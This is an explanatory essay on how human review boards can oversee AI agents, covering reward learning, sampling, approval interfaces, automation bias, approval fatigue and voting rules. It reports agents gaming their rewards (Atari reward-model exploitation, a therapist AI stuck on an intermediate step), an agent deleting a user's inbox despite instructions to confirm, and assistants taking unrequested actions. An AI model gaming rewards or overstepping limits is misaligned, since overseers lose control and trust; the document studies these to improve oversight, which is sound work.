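The number is so large because of the division by *p*. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In a simplified version of the proof, outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. To meet a threshold of 0.5, the reward has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups, which requires an average of at least about 9 bits per group across all million. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues guessed that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

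A board that sent one bit a week would need more than 170,000 years to convey 9 million bits. Comparisons provide information much faster. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that people comparing pairs of short clips provide a few hundred bits per person per hour. At 300 bits an hour, seven people working full time would need about two years. If *p* were one in a billion, they would need about 2,000 years.

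These figures show how little information a verdict conveys, but they don't prove that a board would fail. The theorem covers a reward fixed in advance, whereas a board that corrects the reward later can learn which outcomes the agent can attain. In the simplified version, a board that knew which of the million groups was attainable would need only about 9 bits to meet the same threshold. This is an inference from the proof, not one of its results. Correcting the reward later also works only if the board learns about the danger before the agent acts on it.

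Marklund and colleagues expect continual correction to help because the designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn from its surroundings what people want. They leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe. They also prove that a reward with very little information can still be useful if the agent is weak enough. Developers could limit the agent by, for example, keeping its behaviour close to a trusted starting point or ending its training early. This could compensate for a board that conveys little information, but it would make the agent less useful.

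The argument's weakest assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are much more regular, and someone who objects to one blackout will object to most. Marklund and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where learning the value of one outcome reveals the values of the rest. They argued that the required information would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That is a plausible guess, but if it is wrong, a safe reward may need far less information.

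Small errors in a reward can have large effects, so a reward that is nearly right may not be good enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can be in one of three states. A resting state is worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step is worth −1, and the goal is worth, say, 100. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the resting state, and getting from there to the intermediate step takes 1,000 attempts on average. An agent that always pursues the goal averages about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy reward mistakenly gives the intermediate step +1, an error of 2 points on a scale that runs to 100. The agent can collect 1 per step by staying there forever, so it never goes on to the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

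One practical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment might begin by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then build up to longer periods. If the reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI scores best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The provider would surely notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step, which would also need fixing. However many fixes have been made, a board can't conclude from them that no more will be needed.

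### Feedback during training and feedback at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence on how correction works in practice. The researchers trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the score. The reward came from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. People kept comparing new clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward model kept learning while the agent did. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

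The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, which worked poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only from clips of the agent's clumsy early play, so it was unreliable once the agent improved and reached situations those clips did not cover.

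The researchers asked for comparisons throughout training, but most often at the start. The rate fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so after twice as many steps they asked half as often. The period from step 1 million to step 2 million therefore gets as many comparisons as the period from step 10 million to step 20 million. This schedule suits an agent whose behaviour changes quickly at first and more slowly later, but it would suit a board less well if the agent could suddenly discover a new strategy late in training, as the boat-racing agent might have discovered its lagoon.

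Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of stopping the feedback more directly. They trained agents on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, or about one comparison for every eight minutes of play. They then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than those trained with continuing feedback. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the frozen model's reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

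These reward models had already been through a full course of correction with a different agent. That closed the loopholes the first agent found, but the second agent found others. A board that has supervised one version of an agent for years may therefore have to start over when the developers train a new one.

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of this type when annotators kept giving feedback. The agents still sometimes found loopholes, and their real scores fell temporarily, especially when some comparisons were wrong. But once the bad behaviour was common enough to appear in the clips, the annotators could mark it down.

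Most of this feedback came from a program that had access to the real score and used it to compare the clips. Fatigue and impressive-looking clips don't affect such a program's comparisons. Human annotators did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive and pointless behaviour. Frequent corrections to the reward are of limited value if they introduce new faults.

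More recent work has tried to get more out of each correction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a safe but possibly mediocre reference agent. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it agrees with the human preference. Where the two disagree, it tends to lower the reward for the behaviour people rejected instead of raising it for the behaviour they chose. This suits cases like the boat race, in which the score rewarded useless behaviour too highly.

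On a set of tasks designed to lead agents to exploit the reward, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The video service's board could do something similar by comparing the agent's latest evenings of videos with those from an older recommender that it trusts. But in each round, the agent must first act on the faulty reward so that people can see what it does. This is fine in a simulation, but in the real world the board could use the method only if the agent's mistakes were tolerable.

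### Low stakes and irreversible mistakes

Such mistakes are tolerable in what Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 experiments, later called "low-stakes" situations. In these situations, no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. An Atari game easily meets this condition, because the agent can lose thousands of games without harming anyone while its reward model improves.

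Christiano also stated the condition mathematically. Let *ρ* be the largest loss any single decision can cause, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the first of them. The aim is to keep the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a system that does what people want, at most proportional to *ρk*√*T*. Ignoring the constant, if *ρ* is 1 and *k* is 100, the loss after a million decisions is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is at most 0.01 per decision. The bound on the average loss keeps shrinking as the system learns, and halving *k* halves it.

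A board can estimate *ρk*, the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. In the four days before the video service's new rule took effect, the agent served about 160 million sessions. If a bad choice of videos does a viewer at most one cent's worth of harm, the total harm was at most $1.6 million. If it can do $100 worth of harm, because it persuades some viewers to refuse a vaccine, the limit rises to $16 billion. Whether the board's schedule is adequate could therefore depend on how much harm one bad choice can do.

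Good judgement is still necessary when stakes are low, because Christiano's argument assumes that the training signal reflects the real value of each decision. He warned that if people can't understand what a system is doing, their situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming. The mathematical guarantee also applies only to a simple class of learning problems, although he expected neural networks to behave similarly.

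His condition explicitly excludes AI systems that could corrupt their own training or seize control before people can retrain them. More generally, a low average rate of mistakes is not enough when the harm is irreversible. If an agent has a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, its chance of avoiding one over 10,000 decisions is about 37 per cent, and over 100,000 decisions it is less than 1 in 20,000.

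Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can, at each step, either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent never learns how dangerous its own actions were, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Plaut and colleagues wanted the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor over its whole life while asking less and less often.

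They proved that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, in some situations an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause one. So no fixed number of reviews by a board is enough in every possible world, however carefully its members use them.

However, they found that the agent can gradually stop asking under two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and an action the mentor chose in one case must be almost as safe in a case that closely resembles it. The total risk the agent adds to the mentor's own then approaches zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks questions.

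These agents ask for help when a situation is new to them, rather than on a schedule. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which develops the approach further, the agent asks unless its situation is close to one it has already asked about, in which case it follows an ordinary learning method. If the video service's agent worked this way, the board could leave familiar situations to the agent and review only new ones. The agent would have put its first three-hour run of alarming health videos to the board on Monday, before showing it to anyone.

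Much then depends on how the agent measures similarity. A video that makes a false claim about a vaccine can differ from one that makes a true claim by a single word. If the agent rates the two videos as similar, it will treat the false one as familiar and show it without asking the board.

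## What the board is shown: selecting cases and designing the interface

A board that can't review everything needs a rule for choosing which cases it sees, such as asking it about unfamiliar situations. Its members also need a display that lets them tell good behaviour from bad, and enough attention left to use it.

### Choosing the cases

The simplest rule is to review every case, which works if cases are rare or each takes only a moment. Makers of coding agents, which write and run software for their users, have relied on each review being quick. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. A busy user could face hundreds of such requests in a day.

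A board can instead review only high-stakes cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommended something similar in a US government consultation, with only higher-impact or uncertain actions going to human reviewers.

A person or program then has to recognise which cases are high-stakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model read the descriptions of 120 software tools and label what each could do, such as spend money or delete files. Yan then simulated a user who had forbidden one type of action. The model failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools of the forbidden type and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so a model would probably make fewer mistakes with ordinary ones.

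Even with a perfect label for each action, reviewers can miss danger that comes from a series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an agent reads a customer list, saves it in a folder, and later shares the folder with a supplier. Sharing the folder looks routine to a reviewer who doesn't know what the agent put in it.

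A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is dangerous. If a board reviews a share *s* of all decisions and recognises a bad decision with probability *r*, the probability that it finds a fault occurring *n* times is 1 − (1 − *sr*)^*n*. For a board that reviews 1 per cent of decisions, the chances are as follows.

| Times the fault occurs | Chance of finding it if reviewers always recognise it | Chance if they recognise it half the time |
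|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A 1 per cent sample is therefore good for finding repeated faults but nearly useless against a single fatal decision, which has a 99 per cent chance of escaping review. Even a repeated fault does some damage before the board sees it, because the first example sampled is, on average, the hundredth to occur.

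One per cent of the video service's sessions would be 2.8 million a week, far more than seven people could watch. But the board's chance of finding a common pattern depends on how many sessions it reviews, not on their share of the total. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a pattern that affects one session in 10,000, the board must review about 30,000 random sessions. At 50 a week, that would take more than 11 years.

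The board can do better by reviewing cases where the evaluator is likely to be wrong. Some evaluators produce scores that indicate uncertainty. For example, a preference model that gives one output a 52 per cent chance of being chosen is close to guessing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people and AI systems that check facts in AI-written answers. They used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ones, and the combined ratings were better than those of people or the AI alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers sent people 122 test items on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them, or 62 per cent.

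Referring uncertain cases doesn't help when the evaluator is confidently wrong, which is common in over-optimisation. The video service's formula gave the three-hour sessions high scores with no indication of uncertainty. In Yan's test, only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold for referral to the user. Referring the uncertain ones reduced the share that could be missed from 14 to 11 per cent.

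The service could build a separate detector for suspicious sessions, but it would raise far more alarms than a board could review. Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of the sessions that show the alarming health-video pattern and 1 per cent of the rest. In a week when 28,000 of the 280 million sessions show the pattern, it would raise about 25,000 correct alarms and 2.8 million false ones. A board that reviewed 50 of these alarms would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing a real case, compared with 0.5 per cent if it reviewed 50 sessions drawn at random. But after dismissing dozens of false alarms, members may well dismiss a real one too.

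The board should probably use most of its 50 places for alarms and the sessions with the highest rewards. It should keep a few for sessions chosen at random, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for.

### A schedule that loosens over time

A system may need less review as people learn how reliable it is. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan.

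| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages somewhat differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. In both accounts, physicians move from being in the loop to being on the loop after 100 patients.

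The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. Every party has to sign any change, so the company can't loosen the plan by itself.

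A record of no serious adverse events in the first 100 patients is weak evidence of safety. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 100 was seriously harmed. After 500 patients, the chance would fall to 8 per cent. The schedule can therefore reveal common harms before supervision loosens, but it could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 5,000.

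Much of the remaining protection comes from limits on what the AI can prescribe. It chooses from preapproved treatments, can't prescribe oral drugs, and doesn't treat severe acne. An AI that could prescribe any drug would need a much longer first stage.

The agreement target has a different weakness, because physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion may agree partly out of automation bias. Nolla Health told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The figure would be more convincing if each clinician had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

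In the third stage, the 10 per cent sample has a 96 per cent chance of including a mistake the AI makes 30 times, but only a 10 per cent chance of including one it makes once. Reviewing every side effect helps with one-off mistakes if the patient notices and reports the harm.

Utah had already started a similar, larger pilot. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians check its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's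 own. The state's AI office has begun an independent review.

### What a display has to contain

Board members can judge a case only by what the interface shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains.

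A display should describe the action by its consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise agents, recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. Board members also need the reasons for the action, the alternatives, a list of what the evaluator did not measure, and a way to stop the action.

For the video service, a useful display might show that the agent has begun to follow one alarming health video with another, and did so in 28,000 sessions last week. It would give the session's high score as the reason and show the cooking video the agent would otherwise have chosen. It would also note that the evaluator did not measure whether the health claims were true or whether viewers were glad they watched. A button would suspend the pattern, and a line beside it would explain what viewers would get instead.

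The list of what the evaluator doesn't measure is the hardest part to write. Designers can list the omissions they know about, but the harm may come from one they never considered. The display should also show related steps, since the folder in the earlier example looks harmless without its history.

A way to stop the agent has to work even if the agent ignores instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

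A choice between approving and rejecting may also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a mode that lets a person change an action's details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The system must then do what the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out.

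The quiz that Schulman suggested in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* could catch a reviewer who had not read the display, but it would test only what its questions cover. A member could correctly answer five questions about viewing time and revenue without knowing that the vaccine claim in the video was false. Schulman gave no evidence that quizzes help people detect harmful actions.

### Why people overlook errors

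People can miss a problem even when the display shows it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gave the classic explanation. When designers automate most of a job, they leave the operator the tasks that a machine can't do. The operator spends long periods watching a system that usually works, which is exhausting, and must step in when it fails. But stepping in takes skills that the operator no longer practises. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training when a system is automated. A video board could have the same problem if its members have never had to choose videos for anyone.

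Aviation experiments showed how strong automation bias can be. In one, a warning system falsely told pilots to shut down an engine, and all of them did so, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert. Following wrong advice in this way is called an error of commission.

People also make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when controllers worked by hand. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help, since a study of pilots found that a second crew member made no difference to automation bias.

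*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared evidence of this kind with 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these approaches requires.

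In some of Green's examples, people trust the machine too much. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. In other examples, people override the machine but do so badly. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A board is therefore not necessarily doing a good job just because it often overrules its evaluator.

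In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff overrode many errors made by an algorithm that helped them decide which families to investigate. Green's review also mostly covers algorithms that give a prediction or recommendation about one person. A board that asks whether an agent has deleted the wrong files may have an easier task, because it can check the result.

Green cites experiments in which explanations, which policymakers often propose as the remedy, did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people the algorithm's inner workings made them worse at noticing its errors.

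More recent studies suggest that the type of help matters. Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI assistant, which made them more accurate. They relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* showed people the AI's two leading answers to each of the 122 low-confidence items. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

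The video board's display should therefore help members check a health claim themselves, for example by showing a medical source next to it. It should not lead with an AI's opinion that the session was harmless.

A second remedy, which has some experimental support, is to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's suggestion. Green reports that this can improve the decisions people make with the algorithm. The board could easily do this by hiding each session's score until the members had recorded a verdict.

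A forced delay, such as an approve button that stays grey for 30 seconds, is simpler still. But it doesn't make people use the time to think, and there seems to be little evidence that waiting alone helps them catch dangerous actions. Training has limits too. Green notes that automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

### Approval fatigue

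The experiments on automation bias mostly study people who face one decision at a time. People who supervise agents may face hundreds, and many stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, made automated checks of each action the default for most paying users, replacing user approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts.

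Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

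The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic published these results in support of a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. A board with a few important cases should do better than 13.6 per cent, but the decline during long sessions suggests that a board with a heavy workload may get worse as it goes on. If a board recognised only 13.6 per cent of the faults it saw, reviewing a 1 per cent sample would give it a 34 per cent chance of catching a fault repeated 300 times, compared with 95 per cent if it recognised every instance it saw.

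Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users let the agent proceed without approval throughout about 20 per cent of their sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which notes that the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers not to assume that people want what they keep approving, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue.

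The obvious remedy for reviewer fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer gets tired. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions a day. The first guard sends four of them to a fresh reviewer, who stops 90 per cent, or an average of 3.6 a day. The second sends all five, but the tired reviewer stops only 10 per cent, or an average of 0.5 a day. These numbers are invented, and the paper's results come from modelling, not from a study of human reviewers.

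Yan tested the idea on 113 people from outside the software industry, and it did not work as hoped. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven.

A second group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the first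 group.

For a third group, an AI model approved eight actions automatically and sent participants the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent, so a shorter and better-chosen list did not make them more accurate either. All three groups reported a high sense of control, which suggests that a board's confidence is a poor guide to its performance.

Yan added the experiment's last recruits only to the group with standing rules, so assignment was not fully random. Eighteen actions may also be too few to cause much fatigue. And approval wasn't always a mistake from the user's point of view. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which some may have found helpful. Still, the results show that cutting the number of requests is not enough if people don't examine those that remain.

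Making each request more substantial may help more. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject one because they want a different feature, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that plans help people catch dangerous actions.

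A board can measure its attention by planting test cases, as Anthropic did in its study. Suppose 5 of the video board's 50 weekly sessions are fakes with a known fault, and the members catch 16 of the 20 they see in four weeks. That is a detection rate of 80 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Anthropic's test measured attention and did not show that regular tests improve it, but a board with a low score would at least know to review fewer cases or change its display. The fakes can only imitate faults that somebody has already thought of, so the board may do worse when the agent finds a new one.

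## How votes are combined and whether the verdict binds

The main reason to give a controller's job to a board is that one member may notice a fault that another overlooks. This works only if the members don't all overlook the same faults. The verdict also has to bind the people who run the system, or they can ignore a correct vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that adding members to a group can make its majority vote more likely to be right. His result assumes that the group is choosing between two answers, one of them correct, and that every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows,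 if the number of members stays odd to avoid ties.

Suppose a board has five members, each independently right 80 per cent of the time. There are 10 ways to pick which three are right, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5 per cent. The chance is 41 per cent for exactly four and 32.8 per cent for all five. The majority is therefore right 94 per cent of the time, and the board makes less than a third as many mistakes as one member would.

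The same arithmetic works against a board whose members are usually wrong. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time on a board of five and about 7 per cent on a board of 51. The video board might face this problem with a false but plausible claim about a vaccine. If most members would believe it, the board should leave the question to its one doctor.

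### When members make the same mistake

Boards are unlikely to meet the assumption of independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, even a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. The ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but they may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. If one member is wrong, the others are more likely to have been misled too.

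If a misleading display makes all five members judge alike in half of all cases, the board is right 80 per cent of the time in those cases, the same as a single member. In the other half it is right 94 per cent of the time, so its overall accuracy is 87 per cent. Even a board of thousands could not do better than 90 per cent.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied juries whose members all rely on the same evidence. That evidence may be misleading, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and each juror may also misinterpret it. Adding jurors corrects errors of interpretation but not misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

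Suppose the video board's summary of a session supports the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time, and each member interprets the summary correctly 80 per cent of the time. One member reaches the correct verdict in 74 per cent of cases, including a few in which they misread a misleading summary and are right by accident. A majority of five members reaches it in 85 per cent of cases, and adding more members cannot raise the figure above 90 per cent.

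Dietrich and List also proved that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence. In a criminal court, they write, even ten million jurors who all vote "guilty" might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose 10 of every 100 sessions are harmful, and a board judges each session from a summary. The summaries make 9 of the 10 harmful sessions look harmful, but also 9 of the 90 harmless ones. When a huge board unanimously condemns a session, it is right only half the time.

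A board can get around this limit if its members look at different evidence, so that each adds information as well as an opinion. One could watch the videos while another reads viewers' complaints and a third checks the health claims against medical sources. Members should also record their verdicts before they discuss the case, because a confident first speaker could otherwise lead them into the same error.

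Some cases are also much harder than others. Suppose members are right 85 per cent of the time in nine cases out of ten, but only 35 per cent of the time in the confusing tenth. Each member is still right 80 per cent of the time on average. But a board of five is right in 90 per cent of cases, rather than the 94 per cent it would reach if all cases were equally hard, and a board of 51 does hardly any better. In the confusing cases, the board of 51 is right only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single person.

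The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Across all cases, people may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because some cases mislead everybody. Within a group of cases that share the same evidence and circumstances, errors may be independent, but in some such groups people are mostly wrong. The encyclopedia concludes that larger groups may well decide better than smaller ones, but that no realistic group becomes infallible.

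That conclusion assumes that people face misleading cases less often than clear ones. This may not hold for a board that supervises an agent. Bad behaviour earns a high reward only if it looks good to the board, so the bad behaviour that survives training will tend to mislead every member at once.

### How many votes to require

A simple majority rule treats the two errors alike, although missing a harmful session may do far more damage than condemning a harmless one. A board can allow for this by changing the number of votes needed to condemn a session. The following table assumes that the seven members of the video board judge independently and each condemns 80 per cent of harmful sessions and 5 per cent of harmless ones.

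| Votes needed to condemn | Harmful sessions condemned | Harmless sessions condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 21% | almost none |

Requiring two votes would be sensible if a mistaken condemnation does little harm. A board that must be unanimous is much worse at catching harm than any one of its members. But if all seven members judge alike in half of all cases, the choice between the first three rules matters much less, because each catches between 88 and 90 per cent of harmful sessions.

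*Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* proposes a panel that votes on whether to reward good conduct, so a high threshold makes it more likely that good conduct goes unrewarded. With 20 members and a requirement of more than 90 per cent, approval takes at least 19 votes, because 18 is exactly 90 per cent. If each member recognises good conduct 95 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 do and a 38 per cent chance that exactly 19 do. An AGI that behaves well therefore gets its reward in only 74 per cent of periods. If the panel votes weekly, the AGI is wrongly punished about 14 times a year. Rewarding it in 98 per cent of periods would require each member to be right 99 per cent of the time.

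These errors also weaken the incentive to behave well. Approval is worth +1 and no approval is worth −1. If the panel approves good conduct with probability *g* and bad conduct with probability *b*, good conduct earns 2(*g* − *b*) points more on average than bad conduct. The difference is 2 points for a perfect panel but about 1.5 when *g* is 0.74 and *b* is near zero, so the designers would have to make the signals about a third stronger to deter the same misconduct.

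On the other hand, independent mistakes almost never lead the board to approve bad conduct. Even if each member misses it half the time, the chance that at least 19 of the 20 approve is about 1 in 50,000. The board loses this protection when its members share a blind spot. If the AGI does something horrible that leaves no trace in anything the members see, the period looks good to them, and the board approves it 74 per cent of the time. That makes *g* and *b* equal, so the AGI gains nothing by behaving well.

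The proposer saw the threshold as a defence against manipulation, since the AGI would have to win over almost the whole panel and would take a great risk by trying. But any two members can block the reward indefinitely, which gives a small faction, or an outsider who controls it, a great deal of power over the AGI.

The threshold may change how members vote. One member's vote affects the result only if exactly 18 of the other 19 approve. A member who has noticed something worrying might reason that, in that case, 18 colleagues probably would not have missed it, and so vote to approve. If several members share the worry and reason this way, the panel can approve conduct that many of them privately doubt.

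### Whether two people catch more than one

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps catch an automated system's errors. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the design and the numbers. In the experiment, 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 students alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to markers on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

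In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the display while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people had each missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight benefit, but probably not one that large.

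The experiment may underestimate what a good second monitor can do. The co-pilots were not professionals, they had sums to distract them, and they could act on what they saw only by telling the pilot. In a related NASA simulation, real pilots in two-person crews made the same types of error, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

Students whose training covered automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Just telling students that they had to verify every instruction did not produce a significant improvement, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

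In a separate experiment, students without an automated aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while students with one missed 2.44. Removing the aid therefore helped far more with these events than adding a person did, although students with the aid did better over all 100 events. The video board could have one or two members review sessions without seeing the detector's alarms.

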